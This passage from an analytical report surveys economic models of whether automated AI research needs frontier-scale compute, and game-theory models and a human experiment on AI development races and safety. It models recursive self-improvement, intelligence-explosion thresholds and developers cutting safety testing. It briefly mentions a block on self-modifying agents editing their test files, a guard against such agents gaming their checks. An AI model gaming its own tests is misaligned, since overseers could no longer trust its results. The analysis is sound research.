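Open-weight models are cheap to obtain but can be expensive to use. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, which take up 1,400 gigabytes when stored at four bits each. Just holding the model requires at least 18 chips with 80 gigabytes of memory each, which cost about $26,000 a month at $2 an hour per chip. An agent that changes its own weights by training needs considerably more memory. Hobbyists can afford to run smaller models, and Epoch AI found in 2025 that models that fit on a consumer graphics card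 match the frontier models of a year or less earlier.

Builders who only edit a scaffold can pay per use instead. AISI found that a long attack run on its simulated network, at the model developers' advertised prices, cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. V4-Pro completed much less of the attack, but a builder who has to test hundreds of edited agents may accept a weaker model at about a seventieth of Opus 4.6's price.

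Developers with less money depend on a small number of well-funded companies continuing to publish their weights. Alibaba and Meta are among the world's largest technology companies, and even Z.ai and MiniMax have each spent well over $100 million in a year on research computing. These companies decide whether to publish for business reasons, and their decisions can change. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, argued for open models in 2024, but Meta offered its April 2026 model, Muse Spark, only as a paid service, while planning to release open versions of its new models eventually. Alibaba also sold its Qwen 3.6 Plus only as a service. Baidu did the opposite and published ERNIE 4.5 after DeepSeek's success with R1. Chip limits make it harder for Chinese developers to close the gap by training larger models, but the developers still choose whether to publish the models they do train.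 If the leading publishers stopped, the weights already downloaded would remain in use, but a builder relying on them would fall further behind with every new closed model.

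## Economic models of whether automated research needs frontier-scale computing

A developer with little money can rent capable research agents or download a model and run its own. It still needs computing power, both to run the agents and to test their ideas. Whether it could keep up with a richer rival depends on how far research labour can substitute for computing power. Economists have tried to estimate this from AI companies' records, but their estimates so far contradict each other.

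### Whether research labour can replace compute

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, treat AI research as a production process with two inputs, experiment compute K and research labour L. The inputs combine into research output F:

F = (γK^((σ−1)/σ) + (1−γ)L^((σ−1)/σ))^(σ/(σ−1))

Here γ is the weight on compute, and σ is the elasticity of substitution. If σ is above 1, the inputs are substitutes, and a company short of compute can compensate with more or better thinking, such as designing experiments more carefully. If σ is below 1, they are complements, and extra researchers soon run out of compute to test their ideas. At σ = 0, the scarcer input alone determines output.

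The quality of algorithms, A, then improves at the rate θ × A^φ × F^λ, where θ is a constant. The exponent φ is below 1 if proportional gains get harder to find as algorithms improve. The exponent λ is at most 1, because researchers working in parallel duplicate some of each other's work.

Whitfill and Wu use this model to ask when progress would explode with compute held fixed. They suppose that someone has built an AI that can fully replace a human researcher. Better algorithms let the same inference compute run more copies of it, and the copies improve the algorithms further. The condition for an explosion depends on σ:

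- If σ > 1, an explosion requires φ + λ > 1.
- If σ = 1, it requires φ + (1 − γ)λ > 1.
- If σ < 1, it requires φ > 1.

The last condition is very hard to meet. With equal weights and σ = 0.5, for example, even an unlimited number of AI researchers would only double the output of a company whose compute stayed the same. Progress could then explode only if ideas became easier to find as algorithms improved. In that case, a fixed team of people could have set off the explosion without AI, which Whitfill and Wu find implausible. Earlier research suggests that φ + λ might exceed 1, so an explosion is possible if labour and compute are substitutes.

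### Two estimates from the same data

To estimate σ, Whitfill and Wu assembled 27 observations from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, each covering one company in one year. They assume that companies do their research at the lowest cost, so if pay rises 1% relative to the price of compute, a company raises its compute per employee by σ%. They estimate σ at 2.58, which makes labour and compute strong substitutes.

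A second version of the model accounts for the growing size of frontier models. Its input is the number of near-frontier experiments a company can run, which depends on the company's research compute divided by the compute it uses for training. The estimate of σ in this version is −0.10. In theory σ cannot be negative, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero.

The gap matters a great deal to a developer with little compute. Suppose it has as much research labour as its rival but a tenth of the compute, and the two inputs have equal weights. The table applies the formula to several of the estimates and also shows how much labour the developer would need to match its rival.

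| Estimate of σ | Source of the estimate | Output, as a share of the rival's | Labour needed to match the rival |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.58 | First version, all years | 46% | 2.5 times the rival's |
| 1.49 | First version, from 2020 only | 39% | 3.7 times |
| 0.89 | First version, other compute prices | 29% | 24 times |
| about 0 | Second version | 10% | No amount is enough |

The 10% figure depends on both companies training models of the same size. If the smaller company trained models a tenth as large, it could run as many near-frontier experiments as its rival and improve its algorithms just as fast. Its models would still be weaker, because it would have less compute to train them.

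The two versions give different results because one uses the price of compute and the other uses the price of a near-frontier experiment. Compute became much cheaper relative to pay, and companies bought much more of it per employee, which looks like substitution of compute for labour. But models grew so fast that the price of one near-frontier experiment rose faster than pay. Labour's share of spending still fell, which suggests that companies couldn't replace the experiments with labour.

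There is some evidence against the first version. If it were correct, adding training compute to the calculation should not have changed the estimate, but the estimate fell from 2.58 to about zero. The second version depends on weaker data. Nobody outside the companies knows how much compute they spent on research each year, so Whitfill and Wu assumed that it was always a third of training compute, based on one press report about OpenAI in 2024. This assumption makes the number of near-frontier experiments the same for every company in every year, even though they want to measure the effect of that number. The proportion is also hard to reconcile with Epoch AI's later estimate that final training runs took only about a tenth of OpenAI's research compute that year. Using the wrong proportion would not matter if the true one had stayed constant, but a change in the true proportion could distort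 both estimates.

The estimate of 0.89 is another reason for caution. Whitfill and Wu describe it as qualitatively similar to their main result, but their main result is above 1 and this estimate is below 1, where compute becomes a bottleneck. The headcounts also include staff who do no research, and many of the pay figures come from job postings.

Better evidence would have to come from inside the companies. Cunningham and colleagues suggest giving research teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and compute. A cheaper option is to ask managers how much faster they would progress with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both.

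### What small experiments can find

A developer with little compute would do better if small experiments were a good guide to large models. Whitfill and Wu represent this possibility with a multiplier on the number of useful experiments. If a company can learn as much from an experiment a thousandth of the full size, it can run a thousand times as many. They hold the multiplier fixed, but agents that predicted large-scale results better than people do would raise it, and compute would then limit research less.

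At least one improvement found in a small experiment has also worked at large scale. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) recounts the history of a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. In October 2024 a contestant cut the training time by 21% with Muon, a new optimiser (the part of the training program that calculates how to adjust the weights). Moonshot later used Muon to train Kimi K2, which has a trillion parameters. But people found Muon, and two AI-assisted entries in the same contest each saved only about 1%. Karpathy's Autoresearch did better on a single chip. Over two days its agent tried about 700 changes and found about 20 that together cut training time by roughly 11%. Most were adjustments to settings.

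Cunningham and Shetty compare such an agent to a robot that picks apples quickly but reaches only the lower branches. Suppose an agent can reach 40% of the possible improvements. With a small budget, it finds 63% of those, or 25% of the total. With ten times the budget, it finds nearly the full 40% but can go no further. The developer with a tenth of the money therefore gets almost two thirds of what its rival gets. If the poorer developer's agent could reach 60% of the improvements, it would find 38% on the same small budget and nearly match the rival. On this account, access to the newest agents matters more than the number a company can run, so a leader that keeps its best model to itself withholds what a poorer rival needs most. Each new generation of agents brings a jump in progress, followed by sharply diminishing returns until people find deeper ideas or a better agent arrives.

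Many algorithmic improvements, though, help large models more than small ones. Cunningham and colleagues cite work that puts yearly gains in the efficiency of initial training at 1.5 times for small models and 2.5 times at the frontier. Over five years, those rates compound to about 8 times and 98 times. They also describe an extreme case in which better algorithms help only up to a limit set by the available training compute. A developer with a tenth of its rival's training compute then ends up with a hundredth of its capability, as measured by their formula. Large models may benefit more partly because companies that expected to build ever larger models had little reason to search for methods that suit small ones.

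### How strong the feedback loop is

Cunningham and colleagues avoid having to choose a value of σ. They ask how much a gain in algorithmic efficiency feeds back into further gains, and they calculate the strength of this loop by multiplying the elasticities along it:

- **Return to research.** Algorithmic efficiency and research inputs have both roughly tripled each year, so doubling research effort eventually doubles efficiency. This elasticity is 1.
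- **Research effort per point of capability.** This is the unknown, p. Capability is measured in points on Epoch's Capabilities Index.
- **Capability per unit of efficiency.** Tripling efficiency adds about 7 points, which corresponds to an elasticity of 6.5.

Acceleration is self-sustaining only if 1 × p × 6.5 exceeds 1, so each point of capability must raise research productivity by about 15%. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would meet this condition if switching to Opus 4.8 made its research about 15% more productive.

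Anthropic's models gained 16 points of capability between February 2025, when coding agents had no clearly established benefit, and Opus 4.8. If research productivity rose fourfold over those points, as Anthropic's staff estimated for their own work with Mythos Preview, the observed gain is about 9% per point. A 10% gain in efficiency then adds about 0.6 points of capability, which raises research effort by 5.5%. This eventually brings another 5.5% gain in efficiency, then one of about 3%, and later gains shrink toward zero.

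The true figure could be well below 9%, and is about 4% if productivity only doubled. Naam is more sceptical, and concludes in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* that the loop would have to be roughly 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself. But 9% is an average over 16 points, so the recent gain per point could be higher. If the whole fourfold gain had come with the last 8 points, each of those would have added 19%, which is above the threshold. There are signs that the loop is getting stronger. Salvaggio (2026) reports in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* that METR, in its November assessment, attributed 80% of Anthropic's recent acceleration to AI, though with substantial uncertainty. In a note for METR, Parker Whitfill and Tom Cunningham themselves call the calibration "very loose" and say they can't rule out a substantial acceleration.

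Compute enters this model in two ways. One is the cost of running agents. Under some simplifying assumptions, p equals the share of research spending that goes to inference for agents, multiplied by a factor that earlier studies put between 0.15 and 0.3. For p to reach 15%, agents would have to account for about half of all research spending if the factor is 0.3, and all of it if the factor is 0.15. The factor comes from old data, and no company publishes the spending share, but the calculation suggests that a self-sustaining loop would need a very large budget for running agents.

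The other way is through sales. A better model brings in revenue, which buys more compute, which produces a better model. When Cunningham and colleagues include this, the strengths of the research and revenue loops have to add up to more than 1 for progress to keep accelerating. At 9% per point the research loop has a strength of about 0.56, so the revenue loops would have to supply more than about 0.44. Nobody has measured the revenue loops. If they are strong, a company with many customers could keep accelerating while one with the same agents and no customers would slow down. That would favour a few large builders and make their lead compound. Cunningham and colleagues also expect that small differences in technical skill between companies could grow into large differences in capability during an acceleration.

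### The compute that agents run on

In the example of a developer with a tenth of the compute, both companies had the same research labour. That is realistic for people but not for agents, which run on inference compute. In the first version of Whitfill and Wu's model, a company with a tenth of its rival's agents and experiment compute gets 10% of its rival's output, whatever the value of σ.

*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) models the transition from human to automated research. It defines capability as the share of research tasks that agents can do, and efficiency as how much of that work they do per unit of compute. Suppose two companies each have 100 researchers and equally good agents, but one has enough inference compute to do the work of 900 more researchers and the other has enough for 90. Under the paper's central assumption about how far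 one research task can replace another, the model's formula gives the following research output, measured in researchers.

| Tasks that agents can do | Company with more compute | Company with less compute | Second as a share of first |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 100 | 100% |
| Half | about 420 | 190 | 45% |
| Nine tenths | 1,000 | 190 | 19% |

The poorer company stops gaining around the halfway point, because its compute is then fully in use and more capable agents only spread it over more tasks. The companies' research output hardly differed while people did the work, but with automation the difference in compute leads to a difference in output. More efficient agents would help the poorer company, but at Tadepalli's central estimate, efficiency grows about 2.5 times a year, so making up for a tenfold shortage of compute would take two and a half years. Its rival would also gain in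 that time, unless the poorer company kept its improvements secret.

Tadepalli finds that an intelligence explosion with fixed compute requires both capability and efficiency to improve fast enough. If only efficiency improves, the tasks that still need people limit progress, and if only capability improves, the number of automated researchers never grows. Each improves fast enough when its rate of return on research exceeds 1. The central estimates are 3.45 for capability (95% interval 0.60 to 8.22) and 1.07 for efficiency (95% interval 0.45 to 2.52).

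Both conditions held in 49% of 200,000 simulations that varied the inputs within their plausible ranges. Tadepalli warns against reading this as the probability of an explosion. The more robust result is that efficiency was the weaker condition in 80% of the simulations. The growth rate of efficiency is also the largest source of uncertainty about whether an explosion occurs, and published estimates of it differ more than tenfold. The lowest estimate comes from a study that accounted for a nearly 7,000-fold gain in efficiency between 2012 and 2023, and found that all but a factor of 2.6 came from changes whose benefit depends on the scale of training.

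Tadepalli's model leaves out experiment compute, so an explosion it allows could still stall for lack of experiments. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) raises a problem for all these calibrations. Estimates of the return to research come from years when compute was growing very fast, so it is hard to tell how much progress came from better software and how much from more compute.

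### When improvements spread between developers

All these models follow one developer, or the industry as if it were one. Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, adds the exchange of ideas, software, staff and models between developers. For a single developer, the key quantity is a reproduction number like the one that epidemiologists use for a disease:

R = (gain in research productivity from better AI × share of that gain that reaches the next model) ÷ rate at which further progress gets harder

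If R is above 1, an improvement leads to a larger one in the next cycle, and if R is below 1, the improvement's effects fade. In the simplest form of the model, extra compute speeds up progress without changing R, so a rich developer can advance quickly even if its progress isn't self-amplifying.

With several developers, a company's improvements can also come back to it through a competitor. Suppose three similar companies each have an R of 0.6, and each also gains 0.25 from an equal improvement at each of the other two. None of them could sustain the loop alone, but their combined R is 0.6 + 0.25 + 0.25 = 1.1, so the field as a whole accelerates. Improvement could then sustain itself even if no single company had enough compute for the whole loop.

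Burtsev simulates three arrangements and records when the first developer passes each of two capability thresholds, set at 50% and 80% of the way from today's capability to the limit of current methods.

| Arrangement | Research effort | Delay per cycle | Years to first threshold | Years from first to second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closed laboratories | 1.0 | 0.3 years | 10.4 | 6.1 |
| Open ecosystem | 0.8 | 0.5 years | 9.8 | 2.8 |
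| Global competition | 1.2 | 1.0 year | 9.0 | 4.5 |

In the open ecosystem, no company could sustain the loop alone, yet of the three arrangements, this is the one where the field moves fastest between the thresholds and uses the least research effort. Among closed laboratories, the leader starts with an R of exactly 1 and its lead widens gradually. Burtsev chose all the numbers for illustration. The three arrangements also differ in effort, delay and sharing at once, so the table can't isolate the effect of openness. Nobody has measured how much one company's improvements help another.

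Some of a leader's advantage does spread to followers through distillation and published methods such as Muon. But followers need compute to use what they learn, especially if the best methods work mainly at large scale. In Burtsev's simulations, how much a developer can absorb doesn't depend on its compute.

The time needed to build and test each new model also limits how fast a lead can compound. In Burtsev's model, if R is 1.5 and a cycle takes six months, an advantage can at best double about every ten months, however much compute the leader adds. Toby Ord reaches a related result for the most extreme scenarios, finding that capability cannot go to infinity in finite time unless cycles shorten rapidly towards zero. A leader with abundant compute would therefore gain most by shortening its cycles, and it could do so partly by cutting safety testing before each new model.

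## Game-theory models of racing and safety

A developer that cuts safety testing to save time raises the chance that its next AI system does serious harm, which may extend to competitors and the public. Whether the time saved is worth the risk depends partly on what the developer expects its competitors to do, so game theorists have studied the decision with simple models of a race. These models are not based on data from AI companies, and they are useful mainly for identifying which features of a race make it dangerous.

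### A race in which the winner's safety decides the outcome

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models n teams competing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest c − s wins. Its AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

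A team gets a payoff of 1 if it wins with a working AI and 1 − e if a rival does, where e is the team's "enmity" towards that rival. Every team gets 0 if there is a disaster. At e = 0 a team doesn't care who wins, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose that all the teams know each other's capabilities, and that the leader is ahead of the runner-up by Δ. If the leader chooses safety s, the runner-up has two options:

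- **Let the leader win.** The runner-up then expects (1 − e) × s.
- **Overtake.** To make up the gap, it has to choose a safety level below s − Δ. It then wins and expects just under s − Δ.

The runner-up does better by overtaking if s − Δ > (1 − e) × s, or s > Δ/e. The leader therefore chooses s = Δ/e, the highest safety level at which the runner-up gains nothing by overtaking, or complete safety if Δ is at least e. The table shows the resulting chance of disaster.

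| Lead over the runner-up | Enmity 0.4 | Enmity 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 75% | 87.5% |
| 0.3 | 25% | 62.5% |
| 0.6 | 0% | 25% |

With a lead of 0.1 and enmity of 0.8, the leader expects a payoff of 0.125 and the runner-up 0.025. If both had chosen complete safety, the leader would still have won, and the payoffs would have been 1 and 0.2. Racing leaves both much worse off, but neither can safely stop alone. If only the leader chose complete safety, the runner-up would overtake it.

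### Why more teams and more information can raise the risk

Armstrong and colleagues also work out the average risk before anyone knows how capable the teams will turn out to be. Their formulas give these results for maximum enmity (e = 1) and μ = 2:

| What the teams know | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability, including their own | 0% | 60% |
| Only their own capability | 33% | 67% |
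| Everyone's capability | 42% | 67% |

With more teams, the leader is more likely to have a close rival. A team that knows nothing about its position has no special reason to take risks, but a team that learns it is weak takes them because it has little chance of winning otherwise. When two strong teams learn that they are close, both cut safety sharply.

Neither result always holds. Adding teams can lower the risk when each team knows only its own capability, because the weak teams take the risks and are less likely to win against more rivals. If μ is 6 and enmity is 0.5, going from two teams to five lowers the average risk from 2.1% to 0.5%. Full information can also be safer than private information when enmity is low and cutting corners counts for more than skill (a small μ). With two teams and enmity of 0.5, the risk at μ of 0.5 is 67% if every team's capability is public and 78% if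 each team knows only its own. At μ of 6, the risks are 8.1% and 2.1%, so full information is more dangerous.

The finding on information also depends on the assumption that the highest score always wins. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, add luck to a race between two states. If their scores are k₁ and k₂, the first state wins with probability

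1 / (1 + e^(−m(k₁ − k₂)))

where e is now the usual mathematical constant and m is the "decisiveness" of the race. A lead of 0.1 wins 55% of the time when m is 2 and 99% of the time when m is 50. The original model is the extreme case in which m is infinite.

Luck makes cutting corners less attractive, because a small gain in score no longer guarantees victory. States that know they are equally capable become much more careful as a result, while states that can't see their rival's capability respond less. In one example with high enmity, public information is more dangerous than private information only when m is above 6. At m = 6, a state that leads by 0.1 wins about 65% of the time.

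These models bear on the secrecy that is now common at AI companies. Sam McCandlish defends Anthropic's redactions by arguing that openness would help rivals go faster. He may be right, but his argument concerns capability rather than safety. In the models, the effect on safety of hiding how far ahead a company is depends on the kind of race. Secrecy can help when a small lead is nearly decisive, particularly if rivalry is bitter or cutting corners gains a team little. When luck plays a larger part, the race is often safer if everyone knows who is ahead.

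### Races with many rounds

In Armstrong's model, each team makes a single choice. *To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) instead models the race as W development steps. A safe developer pays a cost c at each step, while an unsafe one pays nothing and works s times as fast. Each step brings income b, and whoever finishes first wins a large prize B. A developer that is always unsafe loses everything with probability pᵣ.

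In a simulated population of 100, developers tend to copy the strategy of whoever is doing better instead of calculating the best one. Some are always safe, some are always unsafe, and some start safe and then copy their rival's last move.

In a short race, the prize is worth far more than the income along the way. Suppose unsafe work is 1.5 times as fast as safe work and carries a 60% risk of disaster. The table shows a developer's average payoff per step, ignoring the small income b and setting B/W to 1.

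| Developer's choice | Against a safe rival | Against an unsafe rival |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | 0.5 | 0 |
| Unsafe | 0.6 | 0.3 |

Two safe developers do better than two unsafe ones, but each gains by switching to unsafe work whatever the other does. In general, safety is better for the developers as a group when pᵣ is above 1 − 1/s. Copying leads them to safety only when pᵣ is above 1 − 1/(3s). With s = 1.5, this creates three zones:

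| Risk of disaster from unsafe work | Better for the group | What developers end up doing | Effect of enforcing safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 33% | Unsafe | Unsafe | Slows useful progress |
| 33% to 78% | Safe | Unsafe | Helps |
| Above 78% | Safe | Safe | Little or none |

With five developers in each race instead of two, the middle zone extends from 33% to 94%, because a single unsafe developer can take the prize from all the others. Regulation therefore helps across a wider range of risks when more developers compete.

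In a long race the prize is far off and income matters more, so developers mostly choose safety. They sometimes do so even when the group would earn more by taking risks, and Han and colleagues conclude that policy should encourage risk-taking in those cases. But that advice is fragile, because when the model also lets a disaster hurt the safe rival, the range of conditions in which developers are too cautious shrinks and then disappears.

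A more serious problem with both kinds of advice is that Han and colleagues measure "social welfare" by the average payoff of the developers. If an accident harms people who aren't in the race, unsafe work can be good for the group in the model and bad for everyone else. In the model, a 30% chance of a failed product falls in the same zone as a 30% chance of a catastrophe.

The need for regulation also depends on who competes with whom. In Han's model, any developer may face any other. *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (Cimpeanu, Santos and colleagues, 2020) puts the same game on networks where a few developers have very many competitors and most have few. Unsafe behaviour became much less common on these networks, in both short and long races. A regular grid, in which everyone has the same number of competitors, made almost no difference. The paper suggests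 that a regulator could influence the whole field through a few well-connected developers. A few companies sell models to most of the AI industry, but nobody has established that smaller developers copy their safety practices as the simulation requires.

### Laggards that can still compete

In Armstrong's model, a close race is always the most dangerous. Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022) reach a different conclusion in *Safety Not Guaranteed* by letting two states delay deployment. Each state's knowledge of the technology can rise through three levels. At the first two, a state may deploy the most powerful version it can build, deploy a weaker version that it understands better, or wait until it knows more. At the third, it can deploy without risk. Both states would rather lose than suffer a disaster.

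A state that is far behind with poor technology gives up for now, so the risk rises if it catches up. A state that is behind with fairly good technology may gamble if it badly wants to win, because it can't match the leader safely but has a real chance if it deploys at once. If it caught up, it could reach the same performance with a version it understood better, and the risk would fall. So a gap is more dangerous than a tie when enmity is high and the trailing state is capable. When either enmity or capability is low, the tie is more dangerous or neither state takes any risk.

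In the same model, safety research can increase the total risk of disaster. In one example with low enmity and one state behind, both states avoid the most powerful version they can build if deploying it carries more than about a 20% risk of disaster. If researchers reduce that risk to just under 17%, both states deploy it at every stage of the race, and the total risk rises. The total risk falls again only if researchers make that version safer still. Stafford and colleagues don't conclude that safety research is harmful. At high enmity, the states may already be using the riskiest version, in which case making it safer helps.

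Cheap access to frontier capability could produce capable laggards of this kind. An open-weight developer a few months behind has models good enough to compete with, unlike one that is years behind. But the game-theory model assumes that a laggard can win everything by acting early, whereas a company that rushes out a slightly weaker AI model usually wins only some customers for a while.

### What entry costs change

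High costs keep most organisations out of frontier training, but having fewer competitors does not necessarily make the leader safer. In Armstrong's model with full information, the leader's safety depends only on the enmity between teams and on its lead over the runner-up. The leader would therefore take the same risk if the third, fourth and fifth teams dropped out.

Extra teams matter because they tend to narrow the gap between first and second place, which averages μ/(n + 1) for n teams. With μ = 1, the average gap is 0.33 for two teams and 0.17 for five. But the gap in a single race can be very different from the average. With enmity of 0.8, a race between two teams separated by 0.1 has a disaster risk of 87.5%, while a race among five teams whose leader is 0.6 ahead has a risk of 25%.

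Entry costs can therefore reduce the number of racers without making the race safer. They may even leave only developers with similar resources. Epoch AI estimates, for instance, that OpenAI and Google DeepMind had almost equal computing capacity at the end of 2025. The number of racers matters more in Han's model, but that model assumes that every entrant works equally fast and could win, which isn't true of a start-up with a thousandth of the leaders' computing power.

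The price of compute also affects developers that stay in the race. In *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (2023), Mckay Jensen, Nicholas Emery-Xu and Robert Trager model developers that divide their spending between safety and performance. They find that when the developers are alike, more expensive compute makes them safer only if performance grows faster with spending than safety does. This is roughly because a price rise reduces what developers can buy of both, so the technology becomes less dangerous if performance falls more than safety does, and more dangerous if safety falls more. They also find that a large enough subsidy to one developer can make a disaster very unlikely, which fits Armstrong's result for a large lead. The calculation does not account for the power that such a subsidy would concentrate in that developer.

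### Customers, courts and the limits of competition

Most race models leave out some of the reasons companies have to be careful. Amanda Askell, Miles Brundage and Gillian Hadfield point to customers who avoid unsafe products, courts that make companies pay for harm, and regulators in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019). A company that sells to hospitals or banks could lose more from one bad failure than it gained by launching a month early.

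They don't think these incentives are always enough. Customers may be unable to judge how safe a model is, and some of the harm falls on people who never bought it. Competitive pressure can then lead companies to spend too little on safety. They propose that companies cooperate, which is easier when the companies trust each other, share the benefits of success and have little to lose if another breaks its word.

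Han's model includes a chance that customers discover unsafe work and refuse the product, so it can be used to compare the strength of these incentives with that of the incentive to win the prize. In a long race with the paper's standard values, always-safe developers prevail over unsafe ones only if the disaster risk is above 64% when nobody checks. If unsafe work has a 50% chance of being discovered at each step, they prevail at any level of risk. In a short race, discovery makes almost no difference because the lost income is tiny compared with the prize.

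AI companies are somewhere between the two cases. Anthropic's revenue gives it a lot to lose from a scandal. But the more a company believes it needs recursive self-improvement to keep up with its rivals, the less weight it gives current customers in its decisions. Anthropic's prospectus can be read as expressing this belief.

Economists have also questioned whether more competition always makes a race faster. In *Competition and Innovation: An Inverted-U Relationship* (2005), Philippe Aghion and colleagues studied British industries from 1973 to 1994, using patents to measure innovation and profit margins to measure competition. Innovation rose with competition up to a point, then fell as competition increased further. In their explanation, companies that are level with their rivals innovate to escape competition and earn higher profits. Companies that are behind try less as competition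 gets stronger because they expect less profit from catching up.

At the frontier, this would mean that new rivals push closely matched leaders to work harder but discourage developers further behind. The finding is about how much companies innovate, not how safely, and the data come from ordinary industries where no single invention ended the competition. Combined with Armstrong's model, it is not reassuring, because the companies that speed up are already closely matched.

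### A single winner, and safety that always costs speed

Much of the danger in these models comes from the assumption that one winner takes everything. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) changes this assumption by having companies promise to donate a share of any enormous profits from AI. If the loser values the donations more than its rival's profits, it minds losing less. Suppose that enmity is 0.8, the winner donates half, and companies regard money going to those causes as only 20% as bad as a disaster. Enmity then falls to an effective 0.44, and when the leader is 0.3 ahead, the risk of disaster drops from 62.5% to 32.5%.

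A promise of this kind would have to bind the winner after the race is over, and Bova and colleagues acknowledge that a winner might become powerful enough to evade it. An ordinary market can have a similar effect without any promise. OpenAI and Anthropic both earn large revenues although neither is permanently ahead, so falling behind for some months doesn't mean losing everything. That would change if the first company to automate its research could increase its lead with every new model.

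A losing developer's system can also cause a disaster, so removing the single winner does not remove every danger. When Emery-Xu and colleagues let the loser's precautions count as much as the winner's, the states in their model become less careful. Half the benefit of a state's precautions then comes only if its rival wins, and the state cares little about protecting a rival's success. With enmity of 0.9 and no information about capabilities, a state that was already short of complete safety cuts its precautions by a further 45%.

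The assumption that safety always slows a team down is easier to relax. Let a team's score be c − k × s, where k is the speed lost per unit of safety. The earlier derivation then gives a safety level of Δ/(k × e), up to a maximum of 1. With a lead of 0.1 and enmity of 0.8, halving k from 1 to 0.5 doubles the leader's safety from 0.125 to 0.25. If k is 0.125 or less, even this narrow lead is enough for complete safety.

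Some precautions for self-modifying agents, such as Fu and colleagues' block on edits to the test files, barely slow development and can prevent a wasted search. Other safety work takes months. OpenAI, for example, spent half a year on it before releasing GPT-4. Faster ways to do that work would reduce the pressure to skip it, even if the same companies were competing and the gaps between their progress stayed the same.

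## Experiments in which people and AI models play a development race

People in a development race may not make the choices that game theorists calculate are best. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, paid people to play a simple race and recorded how often they chose the risky option. The researchers had registered two main hypotheses before collecting data, and the results supported neither. Participants chose the risky option about 56% of the time whether the maximum risk was 60% or 90%, and those who had preferred riskier gambles in an earlier task took no more risks in the race than other participants. The researchers chose their other analyses after seeing these results, so the findings from those analyses are exploratory and need confirmation in a new experiment.

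### How the game works

The main analysis covers 338 people recruited online and matched in pairs. Each person played a company in a version of the many-round race model by Han and colleagues. In every round, both players chose Safe or Unsafe at the same time. Safe moved a player forward one step, and Unsafe moved them one and a half. A Safe choice earned 1 point against a rival who chose Safe and 0.6 against one who chose Unsafe, while an Unsafe choice earned 2.4 points against a rival who chose Safe and 2 against one who chose Unsafe. The race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20% chance of ending after each, for an average of nine rounds. Whoever was ahead at the end won 100 points, worth £2, and tied players split the prize.

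Unsafe choices built up a private risk of a setback:

chance of a setback = maximum risk × share of rounds in which the player chose Unsafe

When the maximum chance of a setback was 60%, a player who chose Unsafe in six of nine rounds had a 40% chance of one. A setback wiped out everything the player had earned in the race, but only a winner or a tied player could have one. The loser kept the points from each round, whatever risks they had taken.

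The table shows the average payoff, in points, for players who never change their choice.

| Player's choice and rival's choice | Maximum risk 10% | Maximum risk 60% | Maximum risk 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe against safe | 59 | 59 | 59 |
| Unsafe against unsafe | 61 | 27 | 7 |
| Unsafe against safe | 109 | 49 | 12 |
| Safe against unsafe | 5 | 5 | 5 |

At the two higher risk levels, two players who are always safe do much better than two who are always unsafe. But a player can still gain by choosing Unsafe once in nine rounds against a rival who is always safe, because that one choice wins the race by half a step. Even when the maximum risk is 90%, a single Unsafe choice carries only a 10% chance of a setback, so the player can expect about 99 points instead of 59.

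### Copying the opponent and falling behind

The clearest pattern was that participants tended to follow their opponent. The odds that a participant would choose Unsafe were about 1.8 times as high if the opponent had just done so (coefficient 0.607, with a 95% interval of roughly 1.3 to 2.7 times). Someone who would otherwise choose Unsafe half the time would then choose it about 65% of the time. This estimate applies to a participant who had just chosen Safe and was in an average position in the race, because the model includes interactions, which let the effect of one factor depend on others.

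The size of the effect depends on the method. The researchers had also registered a regression that gives each pair its own baseline level of unsafe play. In that regression the odds were only about 1.3 times as high, and the result narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.057).

The paper's title is about falling behind, but the evidence that falling behind leads to unsafe choices is weaker. When both players had just chosen Safe, each step a participant was behind raised the odds of an unsafe choice by about a third (p = 0.048). The effect is statistically significant only if the model includes the participant's first move; without it, p rises to 0.113. In a simpler model without interaction terms or the first move, participants who were ahead chose Unsafe slightly more often.

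One likely reason for this instability is that unsafe moves put a player ahead. People inclined to choose Unsafe therefore tend to be in front, which can hide any extra risk-taking by those behind. A player's first move roughly measures that inclination, so including it in the analysis removes part of the problem.

The rules also let a player who is too far behind to catch up choose Unsafe and take the higher pay in each round with no chance of a setback. Trailing participants may have been responding to this rule rather than to a fear of losing. A real company that is behind can still suffer a setback.

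The 10% version of the game is a poor comparison for the other two. Fernández Domingos and Han added it after seeing how participants behaved in the first two, and ran it at later dates. Participants chose Unsafe 64% of the time in this version. However, South Africans made up 69% of its participants, compared with 23% in the 60% version and 43% in the 90% version. The difference in Unsafe choices was no longer statistically significant once the analysis accounted for nationality, sex, age and risk preference.

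### Why the experiment cannot measure the effect of competition

Every participant competed against one rival for a single prize that went to whoever was ahead. The experiment had no comparison groups in which people played alone, shared the prize regardless of position, or faced four rivals, so it can't show that competition makes people choose the unsafe option more often. Choosing Unsafe also earned participants 1.4 points more than choosing Safe in every round, whatever the rival did, so they may have chosen it for the money alone.

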